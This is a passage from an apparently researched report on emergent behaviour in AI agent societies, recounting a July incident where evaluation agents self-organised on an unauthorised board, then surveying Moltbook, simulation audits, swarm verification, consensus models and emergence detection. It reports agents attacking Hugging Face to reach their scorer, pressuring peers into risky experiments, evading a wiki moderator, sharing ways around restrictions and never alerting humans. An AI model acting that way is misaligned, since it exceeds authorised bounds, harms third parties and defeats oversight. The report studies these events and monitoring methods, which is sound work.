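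Nobody had appointed this coordinator, and it could not force other agents to obey. It also did not stay in charge of everything. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, including the one whose discovery had made deeper access possible. PHASEONE[big] contributed some assignments and seems to have stopped taking part when they turned up nothing it could use.

Some experiments could crash the agent that ran them or ruin its chance of completing its task. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to postpone it for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent's score was already lost, while the result could save hundreds of others, and the agent appears to have gone ahead. Another volunteer ran a risky test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes,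 the others concluded that it was permanently gone and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Wijk and colleagues found that many agents cited helping their peers as a reason for their actions, and found few signs that agents merely took what others had produced. But the sacrifices were often smaller than they look, since many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the expected answer and had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own, because the likely benefit didn't justify the risk to its task.

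The investigators think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed. They had no equal-budget comparison to support this, but in one case the reason is clear. Scoring starts only when an agent's run ends, so no agent could learn from its own scoring. An agent about to finish could, however, arrange for information to reach others that were still running. As in the experiments with divided facts, communication gave agents information that they could not have gained from extra thinking time.

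The agents also needed rules for the files and tools they shared. They used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal, and they recognised some agents as the "owner" of a resource. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while the file's owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the agent.

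The rules sometimes restrained the group. One agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. It dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a person, but the much more serious attack continued.

At other times the rules failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Another rushed to restore its files after finding that someone had changed them despite a HOLD. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose. Even so, one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

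No agent had an overview of how this developed. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and the first mailbox never received a message. The idea spread only after others saw the second one and copied it. PHASEONE10841 had started the board, but in its reasoning it credited many agents with discovering the channel at the same moment.

### The attack and the decline

On 11 July, after one agent posted a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents active on the board during this period, more than 90% took part. An automated analysis looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. (One agent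 could have several motives.)

Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what an agent did, though at least one refused to take part. The investigators found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an external process ended the runs. Activity then fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

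This sequence suggests that the group depended on its leaders, but the evidence is weak because many ordinary members stopped when the coordinators did. The attack had also produced little that would help trick the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. Some of the group's customs outlasted its members. After 13 July, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its practice of signing messages.

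The basic counts are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The investigators also couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

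The transcripts cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contain outputs that agents falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and the investigators had no access to the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. Their work did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### Human steering on Moltbook

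Before calling a group's behaviour emergent, researchers have to rule out that people directed it. This was the main problem with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. A security flaw allowed people to post as any agent, and about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. People may therefore have directed the posts in which agents seemed, within days of the opening, to have founded a religion, invented a private language and declared humanity obsolete.

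Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from independent activity by looking at when agents posted. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is near zero when posts are evenly spaced and above 1 when the spacing is very irregular.

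Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a coefficient below 0.5, and Li classified these as autonomous. Another 54.8% were above 1, which he took as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral episodes and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one followed suggestions built into the platform, and one was mixed.

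The method probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes at regular intervals and each time posts with probability *p*, independently of what it did before. Its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups scores 0.71, and an agent must post on more than three quarters of them to score below 0.5. Such an agent would never score above 1, so the high scores do suggest some other influence, which could be a person but could also be a technical fault or a change in how active the agent is.

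Li's main check on the method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports a link between irregular timing and attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the posts.

Ordinary activity on Moltbook was much less dramatic than the viral posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to one another, and developed no lasting leaders or shared points of reference. The far smaller population of ExploitGym agents developed conventions and coordinators within a day or two. A likely reason is that they had a common problem and could use one another's results, whereas an agent on Moltbook had little to gain from changing its behaviour.

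### Experiments that hint at the answer

Researchers can also steer agents without noticing. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers. Its name stands for six requirements:

- **Profile:** the agents differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** they respond to one another's actions and not to statistics that the researcher supplies.
- **Memory:** they keep and update what they learn.
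- **Minimal control:** the instructions don't push them towards a result.
- **Unawareness:** they can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the outcome with data about real people.

In the audit, 91.1% of the simulations broke at least one of these rules. Six recent models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment from the instructions in 65.2% of cases. They also classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering the agents too strongly, although their classifications agreed only moderately with those of human experts.

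The audit's authors then repeated five published experiments after removing the hints.

| Experiment | What the original set-up gave away | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Instructions asked for confirmation bias | Share of believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents saw all relationships and recognised the theory | Groups of three that fit the theory fell from 61% to 34% |
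| Passing on a message | Instructions asked for accuracy | The message changed faster |
| Following the herd | Agents saw a count of their peers' answers | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a social network | Agents saw how many friends each agent had | A few agents still gained far more friends than the rest |

Only the last result survived. The fake-news experiment is the clearest failure, since it partly measured whether agents follow an instruction to be biased. But the audit tests whether simulations reproduce human behaviour, which is a stricter standard than whether anything emerges. A group of identical agents breaks the first rule and can't represent a human town, but its behaviour can still be emergent and may matter a great deal to the company that runs the agents.

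The audit also makes results harder to interpret when old experiments are repeated with new models. Only about one in ten of the studies on public goods and shared resources, the category that includes the lake experiment, concealed its purpose well enough. A current model that preserves the fish may have learned restraint, or it may have recognised a famous dilemma and given the answer recommended in the literature.

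### Habits from training

The July incident passes both tests better than most experiments. Nobody is known to have directed the agents, and their instructions didn't suggest communicating. They knew they were being evaluated, but they did the opposite of what an evaluator would want.

Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research by Feng and others in which agents on Moltbook drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents treated strangers' requests as instructions. OpenAI also reported that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If training rewarded runs in which agents got help this way, it may have taught them to look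 for such channels.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a related incident that also began in May. OpenAI agents on web-research tasks found a way to write on a nearly abandoned German programming wiki. They left about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began to delete pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup pages whose names started with "ZZZ". The repetition shows that the July behaviour wasn't a one-off. But agents from the same company probably share much of their training, so the two cases don't show that agents in general would behave this way.

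The July organisation is still emergent in De Wolf and Holvoet's sense even if its agents had learned a tendency to cooperate. Training could have taught every agent to look for peers and accept requests without giving any of them a plan in which PHASEONE[big] hands out the work and a HOLD protects a shared file. Those details came from the agents' interaction, but the tendency to cooperate probably didn't, and a developer could try to change it in training.

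### Swarm, crowd or tribe?

A swarm is a large group of similar agents that react to local signals without fixed roles. The rush into the attack fits this description fairly well. The agents were copies of two models, most joined soon after they read about the breakthrough, and only a quarter of those in the automated analysis cited an assignment or a division of labour. The board also worked partly like an ant trail, since messages stayed there and guided agents that arrived later. Unlike ants, however, the agents addressed messages to one another, appointed recruiters and looked up precedents.

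Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and has studied how people communicate in emergencies, prefers to compare the agents to a crowd in a disaster. When phone networks fail or officials stay silent, people gather on whatever channel still works. They form temporary groups, invent conventions and help strangers. Simon finds each of these patterns among the agents in July. He also finds what he calls an emergent hierarchy, meaning temporary delegation without stable ranks or enforceable commands.

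The comparison has limits. Simon relied on published accounts and matched the behaviour that investigators had found most striking, so he can't say how typical it was. Disaster victims have also lost a channel, whereas these agents never had one.

The most useful part of his analysis distinguishes between coordinating well, holding accurate beliefs and staying within authorised bounds. The agents made progress on coordination but failed at the other two. Their signatures could prove who had sent a message but not whether it was true. Hundreds of agents could agree that a scorer would read their transcripts because they had all read the same document or heard about it from one another, much as rumours spread among people who can't check them.

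One could also call the group a tribe, meaning a community with a shared identity and loyalties that outlast any single task. The agents named themselves, spoke of "peers" and "the collective", and sometimes gave up their own chances for the group. But most belonged to it for no more than a few days, and they had a practical reason to cooperate. Simon found no evidence that their conventions expressed solidarity the way a crowd's hashtags often do. The records don't show whether agents earned reputations that affected how others treated them.

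The crowd comparison fits the whole episode best, and the swarm comparison fits the day of the attack. The two comparisons suggest different ways to stop such a group. If the group depends on coordinators, removing them might be enough. If agents mainly respond to what they read, others can continue the work from the messages left behind, so someone has to close the channel. Closing it may not work for long without better controls between the agents. After OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, a new set of agents built another two days later.

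## Can emergent behaviour be predicted before a system runs?

Predicting what a society will do before it runs would be better than closing its message boards afterwards. Results in logic and computer science show that no prediction method can work for every society. Designers can still predict some properties of some societies, usually by treating the agents as much simpler than they are.

### When the only way to know is to run it

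Weak emergence is behaviour that one can derive only by simulation, so how common it is depends on how many systems lack a shortcut. A growing colony of bacteria has a shortcut. Suppose the colony starts with one bacterium and every bacterium divides in two each generation, with no deaths. To find the number after 30 generations, a program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs more than a billion additions. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 30 steps, and the formula 2³⁰ gives the total directly.

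Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, uses an example like this to explain what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if predicting it takes as many steps as running it. Wolfram studied rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Under Rule 250 the whole row ends up the same colour, which is easy to predict. Matthew Cook proved that under Rule 110 the row can carry out any computation, as Conway's Game of Life can, so both are subject to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

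Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that this rules out little. Several algorithms could each give correct predictions for a broad class of starting rows, even though no single algorithm works for all of them. Under other interpretations, irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only over very long times or when predictions must be perfectly precise. Designers rarely need to predict that far ahead or that precisely. For example, someone who wants to know whether a flock will get past a tower doesn't need the final position of every bird.

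Simulating a system before it starts is also a form of prediction. Simulating a flock of birds takes little computation, but faithfully simulating a language-model team takes as much as running the team itself. Because the models choose words partly at random, one run shows only one of many possible outcomes. *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* proposes combining simulation with statistics to estimate how likely an emergent behaviour is. Such estimates are weak for rare events. A harmful pattern that appears in none of 300 independent test runs could still plausibly occur in 1% of later ones.

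### Edmonds and Bryson's case for experiment

Edmonds and Bryson (2004), in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, applied Turing's result to the engineering of agent societies. Formal design starts from a specification, a precise logical statement of what the system should do. The designer then writes a program and proves that it meets the specification. Edmonds and Bryson showed that no algorithm can write a suitable program for every specification that has one, and that no algorithm can check every program against every specification.

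A perfect checker is impossible because we could use it to find out whether any given program halts on any given input, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. If we number all programs and all inputs, a table of zeros and ones can record which of the first 1,000 programs halt on which of the first 1,000 inputs. Exactly one such table is correct, and a specification can state what makes it correct. There are finitely many possible tables, so the checker could go through them until it found the right one. We could cover any other program and input by using a larger table.

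Even very simple agents can cause this difficulty. In Edmonds and Bryson's example, each agent holds some tokens and has a few fixed plans. At every step it gains one token and gives tokens to other agents according to its current plan. It then chooses its next plan based on whether a particular agent has run out of tokens. Societies of these agents can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, therefore implies that no algorithm can decide for every such society whether it will show a given behaviour, unless all of them do or none does.

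The example requires token counts that can grow without limit. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all their states, but there are usually far too many. Ten agents, each with 100 possible states, have 10²⁰ joint states. The theorems also apply to programs without agents, and programmers still prove useful things about them. A designer can still prove a particular property of a particular society, or choose a design simple enough to check.

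Edmonds and Bryson's practical argument is harder to answer. A specification describes the surroundings the designer expects, but people and other programs adapt to a new system. Fraud-detection software, for instance, changes the kind of fraud people attempt. Wooldridge and Jennings had advised designers to use no more than about ten agents, and not to make them too complex or let them communicate too much. Edmonds and Bryson objected that this advice rules out the messy environments where people need such systems. The large language-model teams of 2026 go against all of Wooldridge and Jennings's advice.

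They recommended treating the intended behaviour as a hypothesis. Programmers would publish reusable code with testable claims about what it does, and would report the range of settings they tried, the number of runs and the results. A flocking program might come with the claim that 50 to 200 birds re-form a single flock within a minute of passing an obstacle. Anyone who wanted to use 2,000 birds would then know that the program had not been tested with that many.

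Experiments can't replace theory, however. A system with 30 on-off switches has more than a billion possible settings, and tests can cover only a few. Without a theory, there is little reason to expect an untested setting to behave like a tested one. Bar-Yam (2015), in *The limits of phenomenology*, analyses how much information observations can provide and concludes that theory is even more essential for complex systems.

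### Predictable averages

Average behaviour can be predicted in some societies of agents, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced language-model agents with simple formulas fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's decisions, then investigated when a single average agent can stand in for the whole society.

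How well emergent behaviour can be predicted depends mainly on what the agents perceive. If they all see the same signal, such as the inflation rate, their remaining differences are random and tend to cancel out, so the prediction error falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. A society 100 times as large therefore has one tenth of the error. If everyone in a community receives the same misleading signal, their errors don't cancel, however many members the community has, although adding more communities does reduce the error.

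Even misreadings that agents don't share can cause a prediction error that persists at any population size. Suppose an agent chooses to work 90% of the time when it reads a signal correctly, 95% when it reads the signal as too high, and 75% when it reads it as too low. If half the agents read it as too high and half as too low, 85% of them will work. A model of the average agent predicts 90%, because the misreadings cancel out in the average.

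Itkin tested these ideas on 13 sets of decisions by models from five companies, and the main predictions held for 12 of them. The test populations were fitted formulas rather than running language models. The results therefore support the theory of averaging but are weaker evidence that real agents in a group would behave as the formulas do.

Some patterns are also easy to predict because they are largely built into the simulation. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, language-model households decide whether to work and how much to spend. It reproduced a realistic link between output and unemployment, but Itkin obtained an even stronger link with households that decided whether to work by flipping a coin. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working, so the link is not evidence that the households behave realistically.

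Averages can also depend on details that a simple model leaves out. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that averaged models of the Game of Life could reproduce its large-scale properties after being fitted to simulation data, but a model built from the rules for single cells failed to predict them.

### Checking a swarm of any size

When an average isn't enough, a designer may be able to prove that a property holds by using a model checker, a program that tests the property against every state a system can reach. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, which often limits direct checking to a few agents. A proof for one number of agents also doesn't cover a larger number. Ten flying robots might hold a formation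 that falls apart when an eleventh joins.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, found a way to cover all sufficiently large swarms at once. They call a property emergent if there is a threshold *t* such that every swarm of *t* or more robots has it. All the robots follow the same rules and have a finite number of possible states. The method works as follows:

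1. Track individually only the few robots that the property mentions. For the rest, record just which states are occupied by at least one robot. This model stays finite however many robots there are.
2. List the model's possible histories, and cut off each repeating cycle once further repetitions can't affect the property.
3. Work out how many robots it takes to produce each history. Add the largest of these numbers to the number of robots tracked individually to get *t*.
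4. Use an ordinary model checker on a swarm of exactly *t* robots.

Once a swarm has *t* robots, adding more does not change whether the property holds. This is because an extra robot can always copy an existing one, so adding robots never removes a possible behaviour. The result requires each robot to respond to which actions its neighbours take, not to how many neighbours take them.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried the method on a simplified version of the Beta algorithm, which is supposed to make robots gather. The robots moved on a 5-by-5 grid whose opposite edges joined up. The property was that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. The calculation gave *t* = 16. A model checker would find that the property fails at that swarm size, and therefore in every larger swarm, which simulations could not have shown because they can't cover every size.

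The example is less informative about the Beta algorithm itself, because Kouvaros and Lomuscio set *β* to zero. As the paper states the rule, a robot turns back when fewer than *β* of its neighbours can still detect a robot it has lost, so with *β* at zero the rule would never apply. The robots might do better with a higher value.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano) calculates the largest share of faulty agents that a system can tolerate. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano) allows agents to act at random, but only for properties that concern a limited period. The general problem for random agents is undecidable, so the procedure in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic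 Swarm Systems* (also Lomuscio and Pirovano) can't settle every case.

The method can even handle a very small neural network. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) studies agents that can either guard their colony or rest. An agent that guards loses two points of health. An agent that rests regains one point if another agent is on guard, but every agent loses three if nobody is. A network with two layers of four neurons determines whether an agent is willing to guard.

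With only two agents, at least one always died within three steps. With three or more, two could still be alive after five steps, but survival was not guaranteed whatever the other agents chose. That guarantee failed after one step because an agent willing to guard could still choose to rest. Checking six agents directly over four steps did not finish within the one-hour limit, whereas the new method needed to check only groups of two and three. Large language models, with billions of parameters, are far too large for this method.

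### Consensus and the physics of magnets

Another approach is to measure how single agents respond to a group and then calculate what the group will do. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups of agents choosing between two meaningless options, with half the agents starting on each. At every step, a program picked an agent at random, showed it all the other agents' current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. The program also randomly swapped the letters used to name the options, to cancel out any preference for a particular letter.

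Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, 0.2 when 60 out of 100 agents support the first option, and 1 when all of them do. The probability that the next agent chooses the first option is approximately

*p* = (1 + tanh(*b* · *m*)) / 2

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *b*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When *b* is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when *b* is very large, it nearly always joins the larger side. The formula fitted all ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

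Suppose 60 out of 100 agents support the first option. If *b* = 0.8, the next agent chooses that option with probability 57.9%. This is less than its present share, so the majority tends to shrink. The same happens to a majority of any size, so the group keeps drifting back towards an even split.

If *b* = 1.2, the probability is 61.8%, so the majority tends to grow. But at 90 out of 100 agents, the probability is only 87.2%, so the majority shrinks. The group settles where *m* = tanh(*b* · *m*). For *b* = 1.2, this is near *m* = 0.66, or 83 agents against 17. A lasting majority is possible only if *b* is greater than 1.

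Full agreement requires a stronger force. Even when everyone agrees, the next agent chooses the other option with probability of about e^(−2*b*), so a group of *N* agents has about *N* · e^(−2*b*) dissenters at a time. Chance will often bring this number to zero if the average is one or less, so *b* must be at least ½ ln *N*. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same condition more carefully. With *b* = 1.2, only groups of up to about 11 agents can easily become unanimous, and 1,000 agents need a *b* of about 3.5. The time to reach agreement grows slowly with group size when *b* is above the required value, but exponentially when it is below, so in practice a large group with too low a *b* never agrees.

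For most models, *b* fell as the list of choices grew, while the value of *b* needed for agreement rose. The critical group size is the size at which the two are equal. De Marzo and colleagues estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *b* was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

Simulations broadly matched the model. Groups of 50 Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents reached agreement in all 20 runs, while groups of 50 GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. When the researchers repeatedly divided 150 Llama agents according to their choices, they ended up with smaller groups that stayed united. There is less evidence for large groups, since GPT-4 Turbo had only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

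In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a harmful collective state through conformity alone. The experiment didn't test this, because neither option was harmful and the agents had no reason to resist the majority.

Itkin repeated the measurements on newer models and found several with no critical size. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even small majorities in long lists, and DeepSeek's *b* stayed at about 1.9. But Itkin counted any lasting majority as consensus, so he used the threshold *b* = 1. If consensus means full agreement, a *b* of 1.9 is enough only for groups of up to about 45 agents. A larger DeepSeek group would settle with about 97% of its agents on one side.

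Itkin also gave GPT-4o the number of supporters for each option along with the list, and its *b* stopped falling. He concludes that the critical size comes from difficulty reading long lists. But GPT-4o's performance didn't decline with length when he asked it only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences in simple counting tasks. The model seems able to identify the majority in a long list, but less likely to use that information when asked for its own choice. Under either explanation, one extra sentence in the instructions can change the critical size, so a designer has to measure *b* with the exact wording the agents will see.

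### How much faster a team can be

Computer scientists have long had to predict how much time they will save by dividing a job among many machines. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* by Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) applies their results to teams of agents. The simplest is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in sequence, *n* agents can speed up the job by a factor of at most

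1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose one agent needs ten hours for a job, 80% of which can be done in parallel. Ten agents can finish the eight hours of parallel work in 0.8 hours, but the other two hours remain, so the whole job takes 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast. With any number of agents, the job takes at least two hours, so the speedup can never exceed 5. Even if just 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, 10,000 agents can finish it only about 99 times as fast as one.

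Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five identical agents. Each programming job had 20 subtasks, and the researchers controlled how many depended on one another. When they assigned the subtasks in advance, speedups followed the predicted order, with highly parallel jobs gaining the most and highly serial jobs almost nothing. Even on the parallel jobs, the teams overall fell short of the law's limit, although those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below it.

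When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the median team was slower than a single agent, with a speedup of 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned work. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, agents that chose their own work spent less time waiting for a slow teammate.

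Amdahl's law predicts none of these conflicts because it assumes that coordination adds no overhead. It gives an upper limit on speed and doesn't predict how fast a particular team will be. It also doesn't account for token use. On highly serial jobs with assigned work, teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent to finish 1.13 times as fast. A model fitted to completed runs, like the one by Kim and colleagues, can account for coordination, but it needs data from those runs first.

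### Where the assumptions fail

| Method | What the designer must know | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verification for any number of agents | The complete rules of agents with finitely many states | Whether a property holds in every large enough swarm |
| Consensus model | The majority force at the relevant group size | Whether a majority lasts or becomes unanimous |
| Amdahl's law | The share of the work that can run in parallel | The greatest possible speedup |

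Predictions can account for differences between agents if the designer knows the mixture. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method allows any finite number of robot types. In the consensus model, whether a majority can last depends on the average of the agents' majority forces, *b*. If half the agents have *b* = 0.8 and the other half have *b* = 1.6, the average is 1.2 and a majority can last. It settles near *m* = 0.58, compared with 0.66 when every agent has *b* = 1.2. Amdahl's law needs more adjustment because it assumes that all workers are equally fast.

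Learning is a bigger problem. A proof about a swarm applies only to the rules the robots had when it was checked, so retraining them requires a new proof. De Marzo and colleagues measured the majority force in agents without memory, and that force could change if agents remember which peers were right before. Agents may also discover a better way to divide a job, which changes how much of it can run in parallel. The consensus model also assumes that every agent sees the current choices, but groups that react to outdated information can swing back and forth.

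Tools cause the most trouble because they let agents change things that the model treats as fixed. An agent that can write and run its own programs has far more possible states than a robot on a small grid. It may also find ways to communicate that the designer didn't include. For example, a model of OpenAI's intended design for the ExploitGym run would have contained no messages between agents, so even a flawless proof about that model would not have held for the real system. Running a few test agents with instructions to contact one another by any route might have revealed the problem beforehand. Edmonds and Bryson recommended this kind of experiment.

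## How can a running system detect that something has emerged?

Tests before launch can't cover every situation, so designers also need a way to notice new patterns while a society runs. A person watching a simulated flock can see it form, but a monitoring program needs a calculation that turns the states of thousands of agents into a number or an alarm. Existing methods detect growing order, a change that many agents notice in their own surroundings, states that the agents would not reach separately, or information available only from several agents together.

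### Order as a fall in entropy

Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006), in *Quantitative Emergence*, define emergence as order that forms out of disorder through self-organisation. They measure order with entropy, which expresses in bits how evenly the agents spread over the possible values of some attribute. Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, sets out the calculation:

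1. Choose an attribute that every agent has and that takes a limited number of values, such as the zone it is in.
2. Find the share *p* of agents that have each value.
3. Add up *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the values. The sum is the entropy, *H*.
4. Compare it with *H*max, the entropy of a perfectly even spread.

The relative emergence is then

(*H*max − *H*) / *H*max

Suppose eight self-driving taxis work in a town with four zones. If they are spread evenly, the entropy of their distribution is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If five are in one zone and one is in each of the others, the entropy is 1.55 bits. The crowded zone contributes 5/8 × log₂(8/5) = 0.42 bits, and each of the other three contributes 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.375 bits.

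| Taxis in each zone | Entropy | Relative emergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 bits | 0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.55 bits | 0.23 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 1 |

A computer can repeat this calculation at every time step, even for thousands of agents. The values only rank the states, though. Richter points out that 0.4 means more order than 0.2, but not twice as much.

Low scores are hard to interpret when there are few agents. If the eight taxis picked their zones at random, they would score 0.16 on average and 0.23 or more about 30% of the time. A single score of 0.23 is therefore no evidence that the taxis influence one another. With 800 taxis spread across the zones in the same proportions, random choice would be very unlikely to produce that score.

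The result also depends on which attribute the observer measures. Richter gives the example of nine balls, five of one colour and four of another. The entropy of their colours is 0.99 bits out of a possible 1, so the relative emergence is close to zero, even if the balls are in a neat formation. If eight of the nine balls have the same colour, the entropy of colour falls to 0.50 bits, even if the balls are scattered. An observer can calculate the measure for several attributes at once, and Richter calls the resulting list of values the system's fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't show patterns in attributes the observer left out.

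Different patterns can have the same score because the formula uses only the shares, not which values they belong to. Five taxis in the north score the same as five in the south. Richter found the same problem with simulated chickens on a grid, where the observer calculates the measure separately for rows and columns. On a three-by-three grid, five chickens that form a plus sign in the middle score about 0.14 on both. So do five chickens in an L-shape along two edges, which leaves the middle empty. In Richter's simulation, high readings trigger an intervention. The ambiguity did little damage there because the chickens crowd around a wounded bird and so rarely form the misleading patterns.

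More order isn't necessarily better. Eight taxis in one zone score 1 whether they are serving a concert or blocking a junction, and in both cases the rest of the town has no taxi. An even spread scores 0, even if the taxis coordinated to achieve it. A dispatcher who sends all eight to one zone also produces a score of 1. Mnif and Müller-Schloer's definition excludes that case because the order came from outside, but someone has to check separately where the order came from.

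Later researchers measured change instead of order. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Szabo and Teo, 2015) describes a method by Fisch and others that compares the distribution of the agents' attributes with an earlier one. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the crowd of five taxis moves from the north to the south, the relative emergence stays at 0.23, but the Hellinger distance between the two states is 0.44. The method also handles several attributes with continuous values, such as speed and direction. But estimating the distributions takes much more computation, and users have to make many of the choices themselves.

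### Entropy in conversations

Agents that exchange text have no ready-made list of values to count, as taxis do with zones. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) names three difficulties: how to represent what the agents write, how to estimate entropy when the representation has very many dimensions, and how to keep up when many agents hold long conversations.

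One solution is to convert each message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measure how widely the messages spread. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) proposes using such a measure to track how certain a team is about its solution as it works. It also warns of "pseudo-convergence", in which agents appear to settle on an answer because they ignored key information too early. When all five agents in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates agreed on a wrong answer, an entropy detector would have scored the group as perfectly ordered.

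*Interaction Theater* (2026) used entropy to measure how varied the content was on Moltbook, the social network for agents. To find agents that repeated themselves, it used compression, because two texts with a lot in common take up little more space when compressed together than one does alone. It also checked whether comments related to the posts they appeared under. A detector needs a check like this because agents can produce very varied text without responding to one another.

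### Alarms from the agents themselves

An entropy detector needs the relevant attribute of every agent, but in road traffic or a scattered robot swarm, there may be no single component that can access all of these values. In *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems*, O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke (2017) therefore have the agents themselves detect emergence. Their algorithm, DETect, uses the fact that a macro-level pattern usually affects the agents inside it.

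On an open road, a car's speed has little to do with the distance to the car in front, but in a traffic jam the two rise and fall together. A car can detect this change without any information about the next street. Each agent in DETect uses statistical methods to select which properties of itself and its surroundings to track, then watches for a significant change in how they are related. When it finds one, it consults its neighbours. If enough agents have experienced a similar change at the same time, they conclude that something has emerged and raise an alarm.

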